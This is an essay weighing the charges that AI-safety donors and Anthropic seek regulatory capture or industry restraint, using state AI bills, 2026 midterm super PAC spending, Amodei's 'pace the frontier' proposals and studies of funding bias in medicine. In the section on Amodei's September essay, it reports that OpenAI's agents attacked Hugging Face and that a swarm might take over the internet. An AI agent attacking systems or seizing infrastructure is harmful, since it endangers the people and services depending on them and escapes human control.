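*Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in Tarbell's donor-funded news site Transformer, criticised Amodei for wanting transparency rules first and binding rules later. It argued that if he is right about the danger, this is a "negligently risky bet" and Anthropic should push for stronger regulation quite soon. An accelerationist can say that donors paid for a demand to restrain the industry, while someone who shares Bass's view can say that they paid for more alarm, which is good for Anthropic. If the article had praised Amodei instead, it would have looked like promotion. A critic who would have accepted either article as proof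 has learned nothing from the one that Transformer published.

Anthropic's own behaviour raises the same problem. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange in October 2026 between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups that helped with the July open letter. Calvin had criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would override much state law. His complaints included $500 billion in deals for computing power and a safety policy that no longer commits the company to slowing down on its own. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He noted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.

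Most of the items on Calvin's list could also have an innocent motive. Sacks called it capture when Anthropic supported state laws, and another critic could say the same when Anthropic drafts a bill to override them. Each might be right, if the details of the rule bear it out. But if "capture" covers both, we can't use the label to predict what Anthropic will do next.

Yandle's theory also has this weakness. He wrote in 1999 that once people understand the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which applied the theory to another economist's career in government, also found the phenomenon universal. If nearly every regulation has some sincere supporters and some who profit from it, finding both behind an AI law is no evidence that the law is bad. The useful part of the theory is its prediction that bootleggers will want to close the liquor shops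 but not ban drinking.

A definite prediction lets evidence count for or against a critic's charge. Suppose she thinks that donors are protecting their Anthropic shares, and that a given grantee has an 80% chance of preferring rules that cost Anthropic less than they cost its rivals if she is right, and a 40% chance if she is wrong. Finding that the grantee prefers such rules doubles the odds that she is right. Finding the opposite cuts the odds to a third of what they were, because that result had a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if she is wrong. If she decides afterwards that either result supports her, the odds shouldn't change.

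A critic can make both charges and still be open to correction, as long as she says beforehand which firms she expects to gain and under which rules. If she thinks alarm about AI protects Anthropic at the expense of start-ups, she should expect donor-funded groups to oppose exemptions for small companies. If those groups support the exemptions, she should count that against her view.

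## Who gains and who loses from the rules that donors and grantees support

Besides exemptions for small companies, the two charges differ on how the leading AI companies would respond to the rules that grantees support. If safety philanthropy entrenches those companies, they should support the rules, and if it restrains the industry, they should oppose them. American lawmakers have proposed enough AI rules since 2023 to test this, beginning with a licence to build advanced AI.

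### The licensing dispute of 2023

Sam Altman urged Congress to require licences for companies that develop advanced AI, and in 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included the idea in a legislative framework. Some researchers at think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy also wanted licences. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed plan in April 2023 to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan wasn't final and denied that its donors influence its recommendations. Jason Matheny, RAND's head, recommended licensing to a House committee, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had received an Open Philanthropy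 grant in 2020, also argued for it.

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, objected that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would lock in the lead of firms like OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy wrote, by contrast, that rules aimed at frontier models would create costs only for companies that already have vast resources. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, he argued, because they build less dangerous systems and wouldn't need to comply.

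Levine's answer doesn't really address Raji's worry about who can challenge the leaders. A start-up that hopes to overtake OpenAI would eventually need a licence too, and would apply with less money and fewer lawyers. Amodei's later defence of exemptions has the same weakness.

Anthropic was supposed to be one of the companies that gained from licensing, but in June 2023 one of its co-founders, Jack Clark, wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". People funded by Open Philanthropy were therefore campaigning for a rule that an Anthropic co-founder rejected, which is evidence against the idea that the grantees work for Anthropic. It isn't decisive, because Anthropic was two years old and may have expected the government to pick OpenAI. Altman's support for licensing fits the capture theory better, since OpenAI was then the clear leader.

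Some of the loudest opponents of AI regulation made Raji's argument too. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quoted Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea". He accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, thought people warning of doom might be helping big companies unintentionally. Tan's claim needs much less evidence than Ng's because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

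### The arithmetic of compliance

Suppose a safety law costs each company $5 million a year in audits, lawyers and reports. An exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue changes the burden like this:

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

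The exemption leaves the smallest company better off than its big rivals. Without it, the law could easily put that company out of business, while the largest would barely notice the cost. The company in the middle, which is the most likely challenger, still pays a hundred times the share of revenue that the largest one does. But that share is only 1%, a nuisance that a company able to train a frontier model can afford.

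For the leading companies, delay probably costs more than paperwork. If the $50 billion company expects its next model to add 10% to its sales, a safety rule that holds the model back for six weeks costs it about $580 million in sales, more than a hundred times the compliance bill. An exempt start-up loses nothing, so a rule like this burdens the rich firms most, as Levine said.

If the rule instead holds back every frontier developer for the same six weeks, the leader loses no customers to its rivals and is still ahead when the six weeks end. A leading company has more to gain from a rule that keeps the companies' ranking fixed than from compliance costs, which critics of regulatory capture usually focus on.

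### Who backed which bill

Since 2023 the most important state bills have relied more on disclosure and safety plans than on licences. The table lists the public positions of companies and groups. An empty cell doesn't mean that nobody objected.

| Rule | What it requires, and of whom | In favour | Opposed or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut models down, for models costing over $100 million to train | Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, as co-sponsors; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
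| California SB 53 (law since 2025) | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue | Encode AI, as co-sponsor; Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Similar disclosure, from developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Anthropic; OpenAI, while asking for a federal law | Andreessen Horowitz |
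| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Disclosure of safety procedures, tests and serious incidents by AI developers | Anthropic | |
| California SB 813 (as introduced in 2025) | Nothing compulsory; developers certified by approved private bodies would gain protection in lawsuits | Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted the idea | |
| Federal pre-emption | A national law that overrides state laws on AI | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Encode AI; Anthropic, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 |

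SB 1047 is the clearest case. Donor-funded groups helped write it, and three of the largest AI developers fought it. This fits the accelerationist charge that such groups restrain the industry, and it's hard to reconcile with the idea that they were working for it. Anthropic first asked lawmakers to narrow the bill, and after they did, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because its focus on large models, which protected start-ups, would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

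Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, opposed SB 1047 on behalf of start-ups. Nearly all of them were too small for the bill to cover, but it could still have hurt them indirectly, because many start-ups build their products on open-weight models that larger companies such as Meta train and publish. If the bill had made Meta liable for what others did with those models, Meta might have stopped publishing them, and the start-ups would have had to rent a model from a competitor.

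The later disclosure laws are a weaker test because they require less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic had preferred them. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, he argued, so detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Transparency would provide evidence for better rules later. This argument is sensible, but such laws also required little change from Anthropic, which already published its safety policies and test results, while making its competitors do the same.

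The record counts against one version of the AI-ethics charge. Grantees co-sponsored bills that contained exemptions for small companies. They have also tended to want stricter rules than Anthropic did. Some wanted licences when Clark didn't, others sponsored SB 1047 before Anthropic would support it, and in October 2026 Encode AI's Nathan Calvin attacked Anthropic's draft of a federal bill. An AI-ethics critic can still answer that a group that disagrees with Anthropic may help it by making its position look moderate.

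### The money in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 AI companies and their executives were spending directly on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First supports stricter rules for AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First's committee, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants lighter regulation.

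| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| The Bores primary in New York | $15 million for Bores | $8 million against him |

These figures, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), seem to show that Leading the Future did better, but it gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. By the end of October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

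The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. He lost a Democratic primary in June even though his side outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The victory cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said that he wouldn't give again. The candidates it supported didn't always agree with it, either. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

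The two networks disagree most about pre-emption, or whether a single national system should replace the states' own safeguards, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties who oppose a "patchwork" of state rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both state laws, so a national law that required less could cancel them.

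Anthropic is funding the side of an election that favors stricter AI rules, while Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is funding the side that opposes them. Neither charge in its simple form explains this split, because Brockman would be spending against his own interests if the rules helped the whole industry, and Anthropic would be if they hurt it. The split is consistent with the narrower claim that the rules help Anthropic against its rivals, and also with a sincere disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

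Public First's money isn't mainly philanthropy, either. Anthropic is a company with shareholders, and its political gifts are much better evidence of what it wants than of what Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn wants. An AI-ethics critic might also point out that one of the network's main beneficiaries was Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly beat a more left-wing challenger. The network's help for her came to more than $1.6 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But she has since promised technical standards and accountability for generative AI, and rules for chatbots, so it would be a stretch to say that the money bought the industry an ally.

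### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The signatories of the July 2026 open letter, which the Stanford Review presents as part of a coordinated campaign, wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The tools would be technical and political, and the effort international. This request is milder than a call for a slowdown, which is how the letter is often described. Notebookcheck also stressed that the letter isn't a demand to stop.

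A copy of the letter's signatures saved that day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Of these signatories, 533 (47%) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. After the letter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, which thezvi took as a reason for hope in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

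The endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies want. A company can easily support research into ways of slowing AI development for possible future use, because it gives up nothing now and gets credit for being responsible. The individual signatures are somewhat better evidence. Staff at Anthropic had shares that were about to become very valuable, and few of them can have thought a slowdown would raise the price. But nearly half of the signatories worked for a company that was doing very well in the AI race, and people who are ahead may find a slower pace more attractive.

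### Amodei's September essay and its critics

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
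2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Altman promised to match the commitment. The second step might need waivers from American antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing on how fast to improve their products.

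Those waivers are the best support for the capture theory. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would help incumbents and "strangle new companies in the cradle", and "cartel" is a fair name for an agreement among leading companies to limit competition. Critics usually object to cartels because they raise prices or hold back products that people want. Amodei thinks some of those products are dangerous, and his purpose is to hold them back. An agreement might serve that purpose and also do the usual harm of a cartel, so antitrust authorities would have to judge whether the companies had agreed to more than safety required.

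The magazine also objects that METR has ties to Anthropic's circle, and reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026, but it would be 40% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year. A small company would need fewer evaluators, and nobody has proposed making it buy the same package. But if a law made Anthropic's arrangements the standard for every company above the threshold, compliance would cost far more than the $5 million in the earlier example, and the middle-sized challenger would struggle to pay.

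In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) criticised the essay from the other direction. He accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The American Conservative warned that regulation would give Anthropic power over everybody else, while Karpf fears that Anthropic will keep power that ought to belong to the public. Both would object to rules that Anthropic had written, but they would disagree about strict rules written by somebody else.

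President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds an answer in the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. It adds that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see how fast an AI system is improving its successor. I think critics should make this practical objection more often, because a company loses little by supporting a limit that nobody can enforce. The embedded evaluators are therefore more important, since the second step would depend mostly on trust without them.

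### The November proposals

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or government-licensed private bodies would test models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would wait before using a powerful new model to build the next one, and could advance further only if its safety measures kept up.

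Anthropic has also begun following some of this voluntarily. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that fears losing its lead might well wait two weeks alone and three months if everyone else had to, but a company that wants to be seen waiting might do the same.

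Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, claimed that the regulation would rely on institutions "directly controlled" by Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruist movement. This goes too far, because government agencies would either do the testing or license the testers. But the post does identify a gap, which Congress could close by refusing licences to evaluators who take money from the company they evaluate or from its major shareholders.

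Others thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quoted Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Casar's bill would threaten Anthropic's business much more than Amodei's plan would, so a cynic could see the November essay as an attempt to prevent such a ban.

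### Three reasons to support a rule

A company may support a rule because it expects to gain from it, because it fears what will happen without it, or because it expects some rule anyway and wants to influence the wording. The last motive has become more plausible since the midterms. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and might have to survive a veto.

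Public support for "regulation" fits all three motives. The details of a rule separate them better:

| Detail | Expects to gain | Fears the danger | Expects a rule anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | Wants to cover as many rivals as possible | Would exempt weak models, but no dangerous ones | Accepts whatever exemption is likely to pass |
| Open-weight models | Wants limits even on harmless ones | Wants limits on dangerous ones | Cares mainly about its own duties |
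| Cost to the supporter | Accepts it if rivals lose more | Accepts a large cost | Tries to reduce it |
| State laws | Wants a national law it helped write to replace them | Wants a national minimum that states can exceed | Wants one national law to replace them |

The laws Anthropic supported have exemptions for small companies, which is evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. But a revenue threshold isn't quite what a company worried about dangerous AI should want, because a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could train a very dangerous model and escape the heaviest duties. Amodei's June proposal instead used a threshold of computing power, which fits that worry better but gives less protection to a small company with an ambitious model.

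Anthropic's position on open-weight models is harder to interpret. When other companies signed a letter supporting these models in July 2026, Anthropic did not. According to Willison, it said three days later that it had never advocated a ban. It did ask for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which would protect Anthropic's product as well as American security. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposed that Amodei show his sincerity by calling for a law that makes companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. The law would cost Anthropic a lot of money. But nobody can recall published weights, so someone who sincerely feared AI-made biological weapons would refuse too, and a refusal wouldn't reveal the motive. A better test is whether Anthropic would let developers publish the weights of any model that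 passes the same safety tests as its own.

The most useful evidence for judging OpenAI is how much each proposal would have burdened it. Altman asked for licences when Congress was nowhere near requiring them, and the company endorsed a letter that imposed no duties on it. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, about a week before the California legislature passed the bill. OpenAI seems to prefer regulation that is unlikely to bind it soon. Its support for the RAISE Act is only a partial exception, because California had already imposed similar duties by then.

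Anthropic has accepted more. The six-week delay probably cost it something, and a government power to block its training runs could cost it a great deal. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the safety rules. SB 813, as introduced, would have given certified developers protection in court, which a company seeking only its own advantage would presumably want. None of this rules out capture, because a rule that hurts the leading company can hurt the second-place company more.

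Anthropic's record on state laws is mixed. The draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden much state law, which suits a company that wants a single rule it helped to write. In November Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, which is what someone worried about weak federal rules should want. He may have been persuaded by critics such as Calvin, or he may have been responding to the midterm results. If Anthropic's lobbyists later support a national bill that stops states from setting stricter rules, then the October draft better reflected what the company wants.

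## What each charge predicts about research findings

As with support for a rule, the two charges can be tested against the details of donor-funded AI research. Alarming findings alone are not enough evidence for either charge, because both predict them and AI may in fact be alarming. Identifying more informative findings requires some idea of how a donor's money could affect a finding.

### How money can affect findings without fraud

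A funder who wants a particular answer rarely needs anyone to invent data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways technology companies can bias the scientific record even when every published study is honest.

One way a funder can skew what the public knows is to pay for true answers to convenient questions. Coca-Cola has funded a lot of research on the link between obesity and inactivity. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a survey of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. Exercise does matter, so good scientists could do this work well and still leave the public with a lopsided picture. An AI safety donor who funds work on biological weapons but not on biased hiring software has a similar effect.

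*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines industry ties in 295 articles from leading journals. About half had an author with recent ties to a technology company. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and sparse in research on platform dynamics. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred to have users blamed, but the figures don't establish that the companies caused it.

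Researchers' choices in designing a study can also affect whether they report an effect. Meta's researchers used a lenient standard of statistical significance (P below 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Later studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, which Meta ran with academics, used a much stricter one. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump, but the P value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They reported no significant effect, though the result would have been significant by the well-being study's standard.

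Researchers who test AI face similar choices. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Given 20 independent attempts, it will succeed at least once 64% of the time. Researchers could accurately report either that the model "can" do the task or that it fails 95% of the time. The choice of comparison also matters. Many industry-funded drug trials have compared the sponsor's drug only with a placebo or another of the sponsor's own products, not with a competitor's drug that might be better. A test of whether a chatbot helps people plan an attack would have the same flaw if nobody checked how far they would get with a search engine.

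Funders and researchers can also leave results unpublished. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook publication about a failed measure against hate speech, though some of the company's measures have presumably failed. A nonprofit lab might do this more innocently, since a team that spends a month finding that a model is harmless may move on to a more interesting project.

### Changing researchers' minds or choosing researchers

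A funder could cause all of this by pressuring its researchers. It could also get much the same results by choosing researchers who already hold the views it likes and then leaving them alone. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection and illustrate it with a medical disaster.

In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's team at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and others judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days rather than years to measure. Drug companies funded Morganroth's side, whose researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their measure became the standard even among scientists without industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that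 the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before and after he took the companies' money, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies had also funded Roger Winkle, whose case differed only because he changed his mind. They cancelled his contracts when he found deadly side effects and started testing the drugs more rigorously.

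A donor can raise the share of alarming studies by choosing which researchers to fund, without changing anyone's methods or views. Suppose ten researchers each run one study of AI a year. Five use methods that find serious danger 80% of the time, and five use methods that find it 20% of the time, so on average half of the studies are alarming. If a donor then pays the first five to run three studies each, an average of 13 of the 20 studies, or 65%, will be alarming.

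Holman and Bruner simulated a more elaborate version with 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. The researchers used different methods, some of which made the worse treatment look good. When industry paid for extra experiments by researchers using those methods, the community became less likely to settle on the better treatment, partly because newcomers copied the methods of the most productive people. Independent funding made things worse if it went to whoever had produced the most, because industry had already made the researchers it funded more productive. To avoid this, independent funders would have had to ignore the work that industry paid for.

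Anthropic's founders and staff are expected to give money. If these new donors choose safety groups by how much each has published, they will reinforce Coefficient Giving's earlier choices, whether those were good or bad.

These two kinds of influence leave different evidence. If a donor changes researchers' conclusions, their views should shift after the grant arrives, and a critic can compare their papers from before and after. If a donor picks researchers who already agree with it, there is no shift to find, so the critic has to look at which applicants were turned down. A grantee who says she feared AI long before anyone paid her is answering the accusation that the donor changed her mind, but not the accusation that it picked her for her views. Selection also doesn't show that she is wrong, since a donor might have picked her because she was right.

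In AI safety, selection seems the more likely of the two. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation. They also warned of a possible monoculture, in which everyone shares the same assumptions. People who share assumptions can reach the same conclusions without a donor telling them what to conclude.

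### The funding effect in medicine

A funding effect is a measured association between who pays for a study and what it reports. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where trials usually declare their funding and are similar enough to compare. The best-known summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. It pooled results from 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

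The table gives risk ratios, which compare how often something happened in industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with how often it happened in other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
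| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Results and conclusions agree | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the other studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored studies did. For conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean 67% on the same assumption. This is a moderate effect. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The interval for harms is too wide to draw a conclusion from.

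Standard checks of research quality didn't explain the bias. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So good procedures alone can't clear a donor-funded AI study of bias. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less with their results, which suggests that reading the data before the summary is a useful check.

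This association doesn't prove that the money changed the findings, because a company may mostly pay for trials of drugs it already has reason to think will work. But that is unlikely to explain everything, especially the gap between results and conclusions.

More recent figures suggest that the share of funding matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with both industry and other funding. An AI safety group with one large donor might likewise deserve a little more suspicion than one with several, though the difference in medicine could also come from the kinds of trial that attract non-industry funding.

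Disclosing industry funding is of limited help because the disclosure often leaves out the sponsor's role. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports that of 192 trials comparing statins with other drugs, 95 declared industry funding, but only 20 of those described the sponsor's role. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had been involved in some way, such as supplying the drug or analysing the data.

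### White hat bias

Researchers can also distort evidence because they think they are doing good. Mark Cope and David Allison named this in *White hat bias* (2010) and defined it as bias that distorts information "in the service of what may be perceived to be righteous ends". They studied how scientists wrote about sugary drinks, which many obesity researchers blamed for obesity, and breastfeeding, which many thought protected against it.

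Cope and Allison read the papers that cited two well-known studies of sugary drinks and obesity, which had mixed results. Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?* quotes their figures. Of the papers citing one study, 84.3% exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks reduces obesity, and only 3.5% understated it. Of those citing the other, 66.7% exaggerated the evidence and none understated it. Some of the descriptions of the studies were false.

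Most of these scientists had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. Sharma notes in *Does White Hat Bias Confound Obesity Research?* that Cope and Allison found publication bias and misrepresentation especially common in studies without industry sponsors. Allison had taken money from the food and drink industry, so his paper with Cope may be biased too. But anyone can check how a paper describes a study it cites, which makes this evidence harder to dismiss than an argument about motives.

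Researchers have since reported similar patterns elsewhere. The Catalog of Bias entry *White hat bias* describes 437 articles that cited a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19. Of these, 55.8% mentioned only benefits and 6.4% only harms, though optimism during the pandemic might also explain the imbalance, according to the entry.

### Which parallel fits which charge

White hat bias is the closer parallel for the accelerationist charge, which holds that the donors fear a catastrophe and want to prevent it, as people who warned about sugary drinks wanted to prevent obesity. Cope and Allison's results make the mild version of the charge quite believable, since sincere people in a neighbouring science overstated a danger without coordination.

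But those results also raise a problem for accelerationists. If scientists exaggerate out of conviction alone, finding exaggeration in AI safety doesn't show that the donors' money caused it. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues for keeping convictions and financial interests apart. Everyone has convictions and a personal history, whereas industry money acts as a "megaphone" that amplifies one set of interests across a whole field. This argument is good when researchers' convictions vary and so partly cancel out, but weaker when one or two philanthropists provide most of the money, because they can amplify a conviction just as a company amplifies an interest.

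Industry sponsorship is the closer parallel for the AI-ethics charge, in which donors or their foundations profit when AI companies do well. The comparison works for claims about what AI can do, since an AI company wants people to believe its product is powerful, just as a drug company wants them to believe its drug works. It works badly for claims about danger, because drug companies don't usually pay for studies showing that their drugs might be deadly.

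*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that industries facing regulation usually deny risks, delay action and complain that there isn't enough evidence yet. Its example from AI is an article by 17 authors, five of whom had business interests in AI that the article didn't disclose. An ordinary funding effect should therefore make research on AI reassuring. Kayser-Bril and other critics believe that AI companies have found a new strategy in which fear is useful. They may be right, but if so, the Cochrane review doesn't support this part of their charge.

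The parallel fits best when a reviewer compares a donor's company with its rivals. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews on artificial sweeteners and weight. Three of the four sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors. With only four sponsored reviews, the size of the difference is uncertain. The paper found a high risk of bias about equally often in both groups, so once again checking the methods wouldn't have revealed which reviews favoured the sponsor.

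### Four hypotheses and what they predict

A fair test needs at least four hypotheses, because the two charges aren't the only possibilities:

- Accelerationist charge: the money rewards findings that help to restrain AI.
- AI-ethics charge: the money rewards findings that help AI companies, above all those the donors own shares in.
- Sincere but biased research: researchers and donors believe in the danger and unintentionally lean toward evidence for it.
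- Unbiased research: the danger is real, and researchers report what they find whichever way it points.

In the table below, "donor-held" means that a safety donor or a donor's foundation owns shares in the company, as with Anthropic. Predictions marked "stated" come from critics. The rest are inferences from the hypotheses, and a supporter of either charge might reasonably change some of them, ideally before looking at the research.

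| | Accelerationist charge | AI-ethics charge | Sincere but biased | Unbiased, real danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed capabilities | Exaggerated, especially dangerous ones (stated) | Exaggerated, in ways that also make the product look valuable (stated) | Fair data, somewhat overstated in summaries and citations | Outsiders who repeat the tests get similar results |
| Long-run danger | Very high (stated) | Very high, so that present harms look minor (stated) | High, with too little doubt | High, with wide uncertainty and open disagreement |
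| Donor-held companies against their rivals | Harsh on all of them | Gentler on the donor-held company | Perhaps slightly gentler on companies run by friends | Differences follow the companies' conduct |
| Present harms | Included when they strengthen the case for restraint | Played down or left out (stated) | Less studied, because they seem less important | Less studied by specialists in catastrophe, but not played down |
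| Open-weight models | Dangerous enough to ban (stated) | Dangerous, especially those that compete with donor-held companies | Risks get more attention than benefits | Depends on the model and on what people can do without it |
| Null results | Missing (stated) | Missing if they make AI look weak | Published, but seldom cited or soon explained away | Published about as often as they occur |
| Remedies proposed | Strict laws or a moratorium (stated) | Voluntary rules, or licences that protect the leaders (stated) | Whatever the community already favoured | Vary with the findings, and sometimes none |
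| Timing | Clustered before votes on bills (stated) | Clustered before fundraising and share sales | Follows new models, with some hurry before a vote | Follows new models and incidents |

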